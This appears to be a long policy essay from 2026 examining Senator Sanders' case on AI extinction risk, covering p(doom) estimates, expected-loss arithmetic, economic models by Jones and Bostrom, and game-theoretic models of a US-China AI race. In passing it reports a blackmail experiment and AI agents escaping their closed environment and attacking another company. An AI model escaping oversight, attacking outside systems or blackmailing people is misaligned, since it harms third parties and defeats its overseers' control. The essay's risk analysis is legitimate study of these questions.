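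He has found a real weakness. If nobody has enough evidence to put the risk at 10%, they can't put it at 0.01% either, let alone zero. A government that acts as if the risk were zero is also relying on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing, but when they test a policy, they consider what happens if the danger is tiny much more carefully than what happens if it isn't.

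Governments also consult experts about rare disasters without first requiring a record of accurate forecasts. Safety studies of nuclear power plants use probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers divide an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, using expert judgement where they lack failure data. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy asked ten earth scientists for the chance that a volcano would erupt through a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But those scientists could date past eruptions nearby, and nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail. AI experts have far less evidence. The precedents are a good reason to ask AI experts for estimates and publish their reasoning, but not to trust those estimates as much as the ones for volcanoes and nuclear plants.

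#### Using a range

A doctoral researcher who joined a discussion on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggested starting with a particular policy and asking how high the risk would have to be to justify what people would give up for it. The researcher's reasoning was that people mostly care about p(doom) because a higher figure makes them willing to give up more to reduce the risk.

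Suppose a government decides that compulsory outside testing of advanced AI models is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and a worldwide halt only if it is above 5%. These thresholds are invented for illustration. If the experts it trusts give estimates from 0.4% to 20%, it should require the tests, because even the lowest estimate is above 0.1%. It cannot decide on the halt without working out which experts are right, because their estimates fall on both sides of 5%.

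On 11 May Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and agree "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour. These steps would probably be worthwhile even if the danger from AI were fairly small. In September he announced a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban requires much more confidence that the danger is large, so the weakness of the 10% figure is a bigger problem for the ban than for the talks.

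Another reader of the essay objected that, even with a range, a government can't judge a policy without knowing what would happen without it. That is easy to define for an asteroid, and fairly easy for climate change. But AI companies try to make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they're told, so it is unclear what Krueger's "if we don't do anything" rules out. Experts could still compare two definite policies, such as present American law and the same law with compulsory testing, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI doom are entirely useless.

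#### What numbers are good for

A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus also replied to the essay. According to a summary of that reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, numerical forecasts show who is consistently right about the progress of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support that kind of forecasting, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

They had also written that if anyone's estimates of the risk deserved weight, it was those of forecasting specialists rather than AI experts. But the superforecasters later proved worse than the AI experts at predicting AI progress, which weakens one reason for preferring the lowest estimates. This comparison was possible because the forecasters gave numbers instead of only saying that rapid progress was "a real chance".

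### The critics on the left

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think Sanders should not have held the panel at all. They played clips of it on their podcast and interrupted them to comment, joined by Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bender and Hanna are suspicious of invented numbers. Hanna read out a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a better than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028, and called the figure random. But while Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate such things, Bender made a much more confident forecast than Hinton's when she said superintelligence is "never gonna happen".

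Some of Bender and Hanna's criticism of Sanders' wording is fair. Bender noted that he moved within seconds from what could happen "if AI becomes smarter than human beings" to saying that billionaires are "now building a runaway train". She also objected that his phrase "many scientists" left out all the scientists who disagree. Sanders said there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the Senate, but Bender and Hanna recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI forums to it and had asked the guests for their p(doom).

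#### Whether the danger is imaginary

Bender describes AI agents as text-producing machines that people have connected to other software, and that therefore take random actions in the world. She thinks the blackmail experiment Tegmark described was interactive fiction. Hanna argues that high scores on standard AI tests are weak evidence of how well AI does real work, and Bender adds that the test questions may have been in the training data.

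These points were easier to defend in May. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed environment and attacked another company. Sanders noted in his August letter that Anthropic and Meta had since reviewed their own models and reported similar escapes. Doubts about the tests don't explain away an attack on a real company. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, but they make it hard to maintain that the danger the panel worried about was wholly made up.

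Bender's description doesn't rule out a disaster either, since a machine can do harm without understanding anything. Zeng made a similar point on the panel. He called present AI "only an information processing system" that doesn't really understand people, and said it could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence, because people misjudge it.

#### Who is responsible

Maréchal objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said nobody talks about bombs as though they had aims of their own, because everyone understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. She thinks talk of AI escaping control hides the role of the people who build, sell and profit from it.

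Sanders does blame the people building his "runaway train", whom he describes as "the richest, most powerful people in the world". Bender acknowledged that the panel sounded as though it held the companies to account, and suspected that this was why it persuaded Sanders. Saying that a company can't control what it has built is also consistent with blaming the company.

On one point Maréchal is close to the panel. *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (Maréchal, 2026) argues that the political project behind AI is to eliminate the need for labour, and asks what will happen to everyone else when the rich no longer need them to work. Tegmark made nearly the same argument when he said things usually end badly for a group that nobody needs, though he expects machines to hold the power afterwards, while she expects billionaires to. On the podcast, however, she called it a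 fallacy that machines could replace everything a human does. This is compatible with her argument about labour, because an employer can sack people and use a worse machine. But the less capable the machines are, the longer their owners will need workers.

#### Whether it distracts from other harms

All three worry that the fear of extinction uses up attention and money. Maréchal said effective altruists are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that progressives ally with them because both dislike the big technology companies. Hanna said SB 1047, a vetoed California AI safety bill, left no room for laws on discrimination, labour protections and copyright. The funding is a good reason to check the arguments about extinction risk carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

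The evidence from Sanders' own campaign is mixed on whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries about AI. He gave most of the panel to the existential threat, but he also asked about children's mental health, and Tegmark spoke at length about a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A few weeks earlier, Maréchal had attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders, and she was impressed by most of it. In the November midterms, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella, so the fear of extinction has not stopped people from acting on the local harms of AI.

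Maréchal also denies that the same policies could serve both causes, because she thinks one of the causes is imaginary. If the danger is real, Sanders' proposed moratorium on new data centres is a counterexample. He told the Senate in February that the moratorium would give people time to protect workers, make AI safe and keep electricity prices down.

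## Whether a 10% risk creates a duty to act

Even if the experts are right that the risk is 10%, Sanders still needs the premise that a 10% chance of so great a loss demands action. Most people would readily accept that premise, but action has drawbacks too. If advanced AI would cure diseases, holding it back would mean that some people die who could have been saved.

### What the arithmetic supports

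Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By this standard, an action is worth taking if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. A treaty against a 10% risk is therefore worth signing only if it would lower that risk by enough to justify its cost.

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If an agreement between governments cut the risk of extinction by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, it would avoid this many expected deaths:

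8.3 billion × 0.10 × 0.20 = 166 million

Nobody thinks that exactly 166 million people will die. Either everyone dies or nobody does, and the figure averages over the two possibilities. The same proportional cut is worth less if the risk is smaller to begin with:

| Risk of extinction | After a cut of one-fifth | Expected deaths avoided | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 166 million | $200,000 |
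| 1% | 0.8% | 16.6 million | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 1.66 million | $2,000 |

The last column values a life at $10 million. US government agencies routinely use figures of about that size for safety policies, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

Even if 10% is a hundred times too high, the agreement would prevent more expected deaths than the 1.3 million that Covid-19 caused in the United States. It would be worth having if it cost less than $2,000 per American. Talks between scientists would easily cost less than that, but a permanent ban might cost more if superintelligence would have made people much richer. These figures assume that the agreement cuts the risk by one-fifth. If it cut the risk by only one-hundredth, every figure in the last two columns would be 20 times smaller.

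None of this counts people who are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that governments don't need to count them, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument from the interests of all future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and democratic governments cannot base policy on such an argument.

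#### How much to spend

Jones estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk from AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his main case, he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount could remove more than half. He finds that the country should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he lets the risk lie anywhere from zero to 10%, the average recommended amount rises to 20.7%. At a risk of 0.1%, the best amount is zero.

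These percentages look too high by Jones' own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. His formula seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years of cost, it would give 15.8% for a 10% risk and zero for a 1% risk.

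In the corrected model, Sanders' 10% risk would justify spending several times the American defence budget on safety, while a 1% risk would justify spending nothing. The difference is this large because Jones assumes safety is very expensive. If a treaty could achieve the same reduction in risk and the only costs were some inspectors and a few lost sales, it would be worth having even at a 0.1% risk.

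### Risks that people already accept

Almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, as Axios pointed out. Its hypothetical example was Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Aviation and nuclear regulators demand risks far lower than 10%. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects airliner makers to keep the chance of each system failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Over ten years of continuous flight, that comes to about one in 11,000 for each such failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. That is about 0.1% over ten years, a hundredth of Sanders' figure, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

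Medicines have no single limit on acceptable risk, because the US Food and Drug Administration weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the people who will take it. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a stomach virus vaccine given to healthy infants, took it off the American market after officials linked it to a dangerous bowel blockage in one or two of every 10,000 infants. But doctors give cancer patients drugs with much worse side effects, because the patients are likely to die without them.

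A 10% risk is therefore far beyond anything regulators would impose on healthy people. The aircraft comparison understates Sanders' case in one respect, since a nervous passenger can refuse to board. If a company builds superintelligence, people who wanted nothing to do with it face the same danger as its shareholders. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). The driver reaches a lifting bridge and asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but a company building superintelligence does not give the public that choice.

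The comparison is also unfair to AI because the passengers give up little by avoiding the risk. One who stays at home loses a trip, and the taxi passengers lose five minutes. Many people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing if it were the last one out of a burning city. Whether advanced AI is more like an ordinary trip or the evacuation depends on what people would lose without it, which the safety figures for planes and reactors don't measure.

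In his Senate speech of 2 December 2026, which Giella reported, Sanders said that the government would investigate the manufacturer if a toy killed or injured children, and that every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers ill. These comparisons vividly illustrate a double standard, but in both the authorities act after people have been hurt, and nobody could investigate after an extinction. Drugs and reactors are better examples for his argument, because their makers need a regulator's approval before the public is exposed to the danger.

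### Better safe than sorry

Sanders used the same speech to declare AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that this had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. No vote followed. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

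Sanders said there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control", and that he would rather be safe than sorry even if some people called him an alarmist. Later that day TMZ asked him whether the genie was already out of the bottle. He said he didn't know, but he wasn't willing to gamble on the future of humanity.

This is a version of the precautionary principle, the view that a serious enough possible harm justifies action before anyone knows its probability well. The strong form of the principle would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised this form because precautions might cause serious harm too. A ban on AI could prevent a disaster, but also a cure for cancer, so the strong form would forbid both AI and the ban.

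Sunstein does defend a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thinks that when the worst case is catastrophic, governments can reasonably take special measures against it even if they cannot reliably estimate its probability. But they still have to consider what the measures cost, whether cheaper ones would be enough, and whether the measures bring catastrophic risks of their own.

Sanders' concern about AI fits this narrower principle quite well. The worst case is as bad as any could be, and the danger is more than a bare possibility, given what OpenAI's agents did in July. But the alternative isn't safe, because a world without superintelligence still has pandemics, nuclear weapons and old age, and a badly designed ban could make some dangers worse.

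Insurance is a good analogy for Sanders' remark that the danger matters even if the experts turn out to be wrong. A homeowner whose house never burns down didn't waste her premiums, because buying insurance was sensible given what she knew at the time. But not every premium is worth paying. She can judge whether the price is fair if she knows roughly how likely a fire is, but not from the need for precaution alone.

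Sanders therefore has a precautionary argument that doesn't depend on the 10% figure, but it supports moderate measures better than drastic ones. To justify drastic measures, he still needs the expected-loss argument, which requires an estimate of the probability.

### Why 10% is not Pascal's mugging

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies an enormous loss by an uncertain probability, and have in mind a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, so the stranger keeps raising the reward until even a one in a trillion chance of getting it has a higher expected value than the wallet. Anyone who always follows expected value then seems to have to hand the wallet over.

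The trick works because the stranger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh any doubt. Sanders' argument is different if it counts only people alive today. The loss can't exceed 8.3 billion lives, so the argument gets weaker as the probability falls, as it should. If a sceptic put the risk at one in a billion, cutting it by a fifth would avoid fewer than two expected deaths, and the sceptic could justifiably ignore it.

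Arguments about existential risk sometimes come close to the mugging. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. *Full speed ahead!* quotes the passage and recalls Häggström's unease at the thought of politicians taking it literally. Among people now alive, a reduction of that size would prevent only 83 expected deaths. More than 99.9999% of the claimed value comes from the vast number of people who might live in the future. On this reasoning, a tiny change in the risk could outweigh everything else a government does.

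People routinely act on risks of 10% or less. They insure their homes against fires that are much less likely, and they take an umbrella for a 10% chance of rain if getting soaked would ruin the day. But a decision to act should depend on how likely the action is to make the difference. If a summit had only a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, the argument for holding it would rest on a tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging, even though the danger itself was large. An agreement that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would have a 1 in 50 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is far too high for that comparison.

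### What delay would cost

In October 2026, Sanders asked Sam Altman which "bad things" the world should accept for the sake of AI, and suggested a global financial crisis or mass extinction as possible answers, according to Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis? Mass Extinction?'* (2026). His question was rhetorical, but economists had already tried to answer it, and some of their answers would surprise him.

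#### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can adopt an AI which either kills everyone at once or makes the economy grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. He calculates the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). Jones assumes a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. If γ is 2 and *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year is 7 − 1/*c*. The value is 6 today and 6.5 for someone who consumes twice as much, and it never reaches 7 at any level of consumption. Americans already have six-sevenths of the value that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have much more to lose than to gain.

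Jones then adds up the value of all future years, counting each one 2% less than the year before, with 1% for impatience and 1% for the ordinary chance of dying. With γ at 2, the total is 325 without the AI and 341.7 if the AI works. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − risk) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the risk must be below 4.9%.

Things change if the AI also improves medicine. If it halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the total after a success is 458, and the highest acceptable risk jumps to 29%. These are the limits for the main cases:

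| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 10% risk is acceptable in five of the nine cases. Three of those are in the top row, which is the hardest to believe because setting γ to exactly 1 implies that any risk short of certain annihilation would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds that unappealing. In the other two rows, money alone never justifies a 10% risk, but longer lives do.

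A small increase in the risk can also reverse the conclusion. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI and faces some risk of extinction in each. At 1% a year and with γ at 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of killing everyone. At 2% a year, the best choice is to switch it off immediately, for every value of γ Jones tries. The tipping point is about 1.7% a year, not far above the 1.05% a year equivalent to 10% over a decade. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include economic growth that doesn't come from advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

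Caring more about the future can favour either caution or risk-taking. When Jones gives future years more weight, with γ at 2, the limit on acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would enjoy the longer lives too.

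All these limits apply to a choice between taking the gamble and giving up the technology for good. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while people make AI safer. His figures can be used to estimate how long a wait would be worthwhile. With γ at 2 and a halved death rate, adopting the AI at a 10% risk is much better than never adopting it, but waiting for the risk to fall to 8% is better still if the wait is shorter than about four years. So even a reader who accepts the longer-lives argument has reason to support a short delay that makes AI safer.

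#### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom has lately argued for faster AI development, although he did as much as anyone to make existential risk a subject of study. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) addresses almost exactly Sanders' argument, that exposing humanity to even a one in ten chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible. Bostrom replies that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure both disease and ageing.

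He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. That limit depends on the 1,400-year estimate, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

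Waiting might make the launch safer, so the 97% is not a recommendation. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the risk falls by a fixed proportion every year while people continue to die of other causes. By his formula, if the risk starts at 10% and safety work reduces it by less than about 20% a year, launching at once is best. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be about 19 months, and the risk at launch would be 3.4%.

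That threshold of 20% is probably much too high. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years that people have left, so 2.5% of them die every year. But the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk by about 6% a year. If it reduced the risk by 20% a year, the best delay would be about five and a half years, whereas Bostrom's assumptions imply launching almost immediately.

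The number of daily deaths also gives a rough limit on how long an agreement could delay AI before doing more harm than good, and that limit depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, very generously, that a successful superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. An agreement that cut a 10% risk by a fifth would avoid 166 million expected deaths. About as many people now die in two years and eight months, so that is the longest delay that could be worthwhile. If the risk were 1%, the limit for the same agreement would be about 98 days, and at 0.1% about ten days. The limit doesn't apply to measures that make AI safer without slowing it down, such as sharing safety research.

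In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is better to reach the point of launch quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the actual system. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, pushing the work into military or secret programmes, requiring a system of control that becomes tyrannical, or never ending. These are objections to a long or badly designed ban more than to cooperation. He thinks the United States and China might usefully agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance.

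#### Who is in the calculation

Bostrom states that he counts only the interests of people alive now. Including future generations could reverse his conclusion, because a ten-year delay would postpone their lives, while extinction would prevent them. He argued in 2003 that, from that point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. But other catastrophes could strike during the wait, which limits how long a delay can be justified. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those other dangers against the danger of AI and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

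Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The expected number of deaths is the same, 830 million. But if a tenth of the population died, more than seven billion people would be left to rebuild, and many people think that makes extinction much more than ten times as bad. Jones says taking this view could lower the acceptable risk.

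Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations ignore what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and few would accept even 1%. Bostrom agrees that people's attitudes to risk matter, and notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He includes moderate caution of this kind in some of his models, where it somewhat lengthens the best delay.

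Häggström's other objection is about consent, and it bears most directly on whether there is a duty to act. A heart patient decides about his own operation, but superintelligence would affect everyone, and people have different interests. Bostrom himself points out that old, ill or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

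No company has anything like that consent. Even if Bostrom's calculations are right and the gamble is a good one, it doesn't follow that a few executives may take it for everyone else. The need for consent gives governments a reason to step in that depends much less on whether the risk is 10% or 1%. It also obliges them to listen if most people understand the danger and would still rather go ahead.

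## Why the response would have to be international

Sanders' third premise, that no country can remove the risk alone, rests on two facts. A government can regulate only the companies its laws reach, and the harm would cross borders. Human extinction would by definition affect every country. A loss of control would probably spread too, because an AI system with an internet connection can attack computers anywhere.

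If one country holds back AI development, companies elsewhere can carry on, and some of the work may move to them. NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* gives the example of a heavy American tax on data centres, which would slow AI only modestly because companies would build more of them abroad. The natural remedy would be a minimum tax that many countries adopt together. One precedent is the 15% minimum tax on multinational corporations, which 136 countries agreed to, although the United States turned out to be the biggest obstacle to it. The problem also extends beyond America and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.

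A country acting alone would leave some of the risk in place. Acting alone might still be right, depending on how much risk it would remove and how much the country would lose by letting others get ahead.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. Each would lose 100 units if humanity were destroyed. The risk of that is 2% if both hold back, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth *G* and the other loses *G*. The 10% comes from Sanders, and the other numbers are illustrative.

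Each country's payoff is its expected loss from destruction, adjusted for *G*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −8 − *G*, B: −8 + *G* |
| **A races** | A: −8 + *G*, B: −8 − *G* | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B holds back, A gets −2 by holding back too and *G* − 8 by racing, so racing is better for A when *G* is above 6. If B races, A gets −8 − *G* by holding back and −10 by racing, so racing is better when *G* is above 2. The same is true for B.

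When *G* is below 2, neither country races, whatever it expects the other to do. Each values cutting the shared risk from 10% to 8% more than the advantage it gives up, so neither needs a treaty or trust in the other to hold back.

When *G* is between 2 and 6, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both would prefer that both hold back, but a country that expects its rival to race will race as well. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A should hold back when *p* is above (*G* − 2)/4. That threshold is 25% when *G* is 3 and 75% when *G* is 5.

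When *G* is above 6, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up with −10, although both could have had −2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each make the best choice for themselves and reach a result they both dislike.

With these numbers, the risk falls by a fifth if one country holds back while the other races, and by four-fifths if both hold back. Sanders' third premise is therefore true here, but that doesn't mean that acting alone is useless or that the countries will manage to act together.

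#### What decides the size of the prize

*G* mostly measures how much power the winner would have over the loser. Suppose Americans think permanent domination by China would be half as bad as human destruction, a loss of 50 rather than 100. If holding back alone gave China a 5% chance of dominating them, *G* would be 2.5 and some trust would be enough to stop the race. At a 20% chance, *G* would be 10 and trust would not help.

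The thresholds also move with the size of the danger. If all three risks are ten times smaller or five times larger, they become:

| Risk if both race | Neither races if *G* is below | Both race if *G* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |

A greater danger discourages governments from racing only if they believe in it. When *G* is 1, regardless of the circumstances, a government that puts the risk at 10% will hold back and one that puts it at 1% will race.

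Tegmark told the panel that a danger like this can lead countries to collaborate "even if they don't trust each other at all", according to Pekingnology's transcript. His example was Reagan and Gorbachev, whose governments each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide. In the game, he is right only when *G* is below the lower threshold, as it was for a nuclear first strike, which would have been suicidal whatever the other side did. The missile buildup doesn't fit that condition, because each superpower kept building partly for fear of falling behind. A race to build AI looks more like that buildup than like a first strike.

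Tegmark answers that there is little to gain from building superintelligence first, because whoever does so gets "the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth". If officials in both countries believed this, the thresholds would rise and *G* would fall, since a country gains no advantage from a system it cannot control. He expects officials to agree eventually, but his argument doesn't work until they do.

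### What research on AI races adds

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, contains the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

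The model also includes enmity, which measures how much each team minds losing. At zero, a team doesn't care who wins. At one, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when ability can count for up to twice as much as skipping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
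|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model is too simple for the percentages to be forecasts, but the pattern is informative. Hostility between teams raises the risk. Extra competitors also raise it here, though the paper finds exceptions when ability matters much more than caution. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know one another's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

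That is awkward for Sanders, who wants scientists from the two countries to share technical information. They could probably share methods for keeping AI under control without revealing how close either country is to superintelligence, but the two kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate.

Secrecy is also a problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. As in the two-country game, the firms keep racing for ever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. Hidden abilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace together, because each has to worry about what the other might be hiding. In the Oxford model, by contrast, the teams cannot make a bargain, so ignorance keeps them cautious.

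Countries also choose more than once. Suppose they play the two-country game every year, with *G* at 10, and each holds back only as long as the other does. A country that breaks the arrangement gains 4 in the first year (2 instead of −2) and loses 8 in every later year (−10 instead of −2). Any government that cares about the next few years therefore does better by holding back, even though it would race if the game were played only once. This reasoning fails if one year's head start is enough to win outright, or if the cheating stays hidden for too long.

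People do seem to respond to each other in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants' attitudes to risk alone did not explain the results. Governments have more at stake and more advice than volunteers in an experiment, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a country will become more careful as it falls behind.

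#### Whether racing pays even for the winner

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the view that the United States should race to AGI out of self-interest: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. Under these assumptions, the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

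They reply that racing has risks that its supporters leave out. For example, a country that expects a rival to dominate it might start a war to prevent that. In the two-country game, a 5% chance of a war half as bad as human destruction would take another 2.5 units from a lone racer and raise the upper threshold from 6 to 8.5. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but a country can influence whether its opponent does. This is the situation in the middle range of the game, where a government that declares a race gives its rival a good reason to race too.

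Supporters of racing can answer that safety researchers need powerful AI systems, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing down would slow safety research too. If so, the gap between the 2% and the 10% is smaller than it is in the game, and holding back achieves less.

### The American case for staying ahead

Sanders' opponents have a serious argument, despite some of their insults. American companies would have to slow down, because courts and journalists would expose those that broke the rules, but China might slow down only on paper. Chinese companies would use the time to catch up, and if AI is anywhere near as powerful as Sanders fears, the leading country could impose its will on the rest. On this view, taking superintelligence seriously is a reason not to let an authoritarian state build it first.

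Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made part of this argument in late March, a month before the panel, when he called the proposed halt to data centre construction "idiocy". He said it "simply means China's going to move quicker" and that "this is one where we can't lose" (The Hill, 2026). At an event the same week, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that if the Chinese win, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Breitbart News, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement in the panel "concerning" (Stoll, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay on his firm's website: "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

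All of these are claims that *G* is large. People who study AI competition disagree about whether the winner of a race could dominate the loser, which is partly an empirical question. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. How bad Chinese domination would be compared with human extinction is a question of values that evidence from 2026 can't settle.

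#### Would China cheat?

The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders' plan for cooperation a dangerous "fantasy" in its headline. The board also said Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations, which is a loose description. Xue listed UN bodies among efforts he called fragmented, and neither man proposed giving those bodies new powers.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than calling cooperation unrealistic. They write that China wants arms control for AI "because Beijing intends to cheat" and so gain an advantage. Cheating means promising to hold back and then racing alone. In the game, a government that trusts its rival's promise gains by cheating only when *G* is above 6. The claim that China would cheat therefore holds only if Beijing sees a very large prize or doesn't believe in the danger.

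Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, have accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning". Their statement, published by the Intelligence Committee, cites smuggled chips, remote access to American technology, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This conduct shows that China badly wants to catch up and that restrictions are hard to enforce. It is weaker evidence that China would break an agreement it had chosen to sign, because China never agreed to America's export controls.

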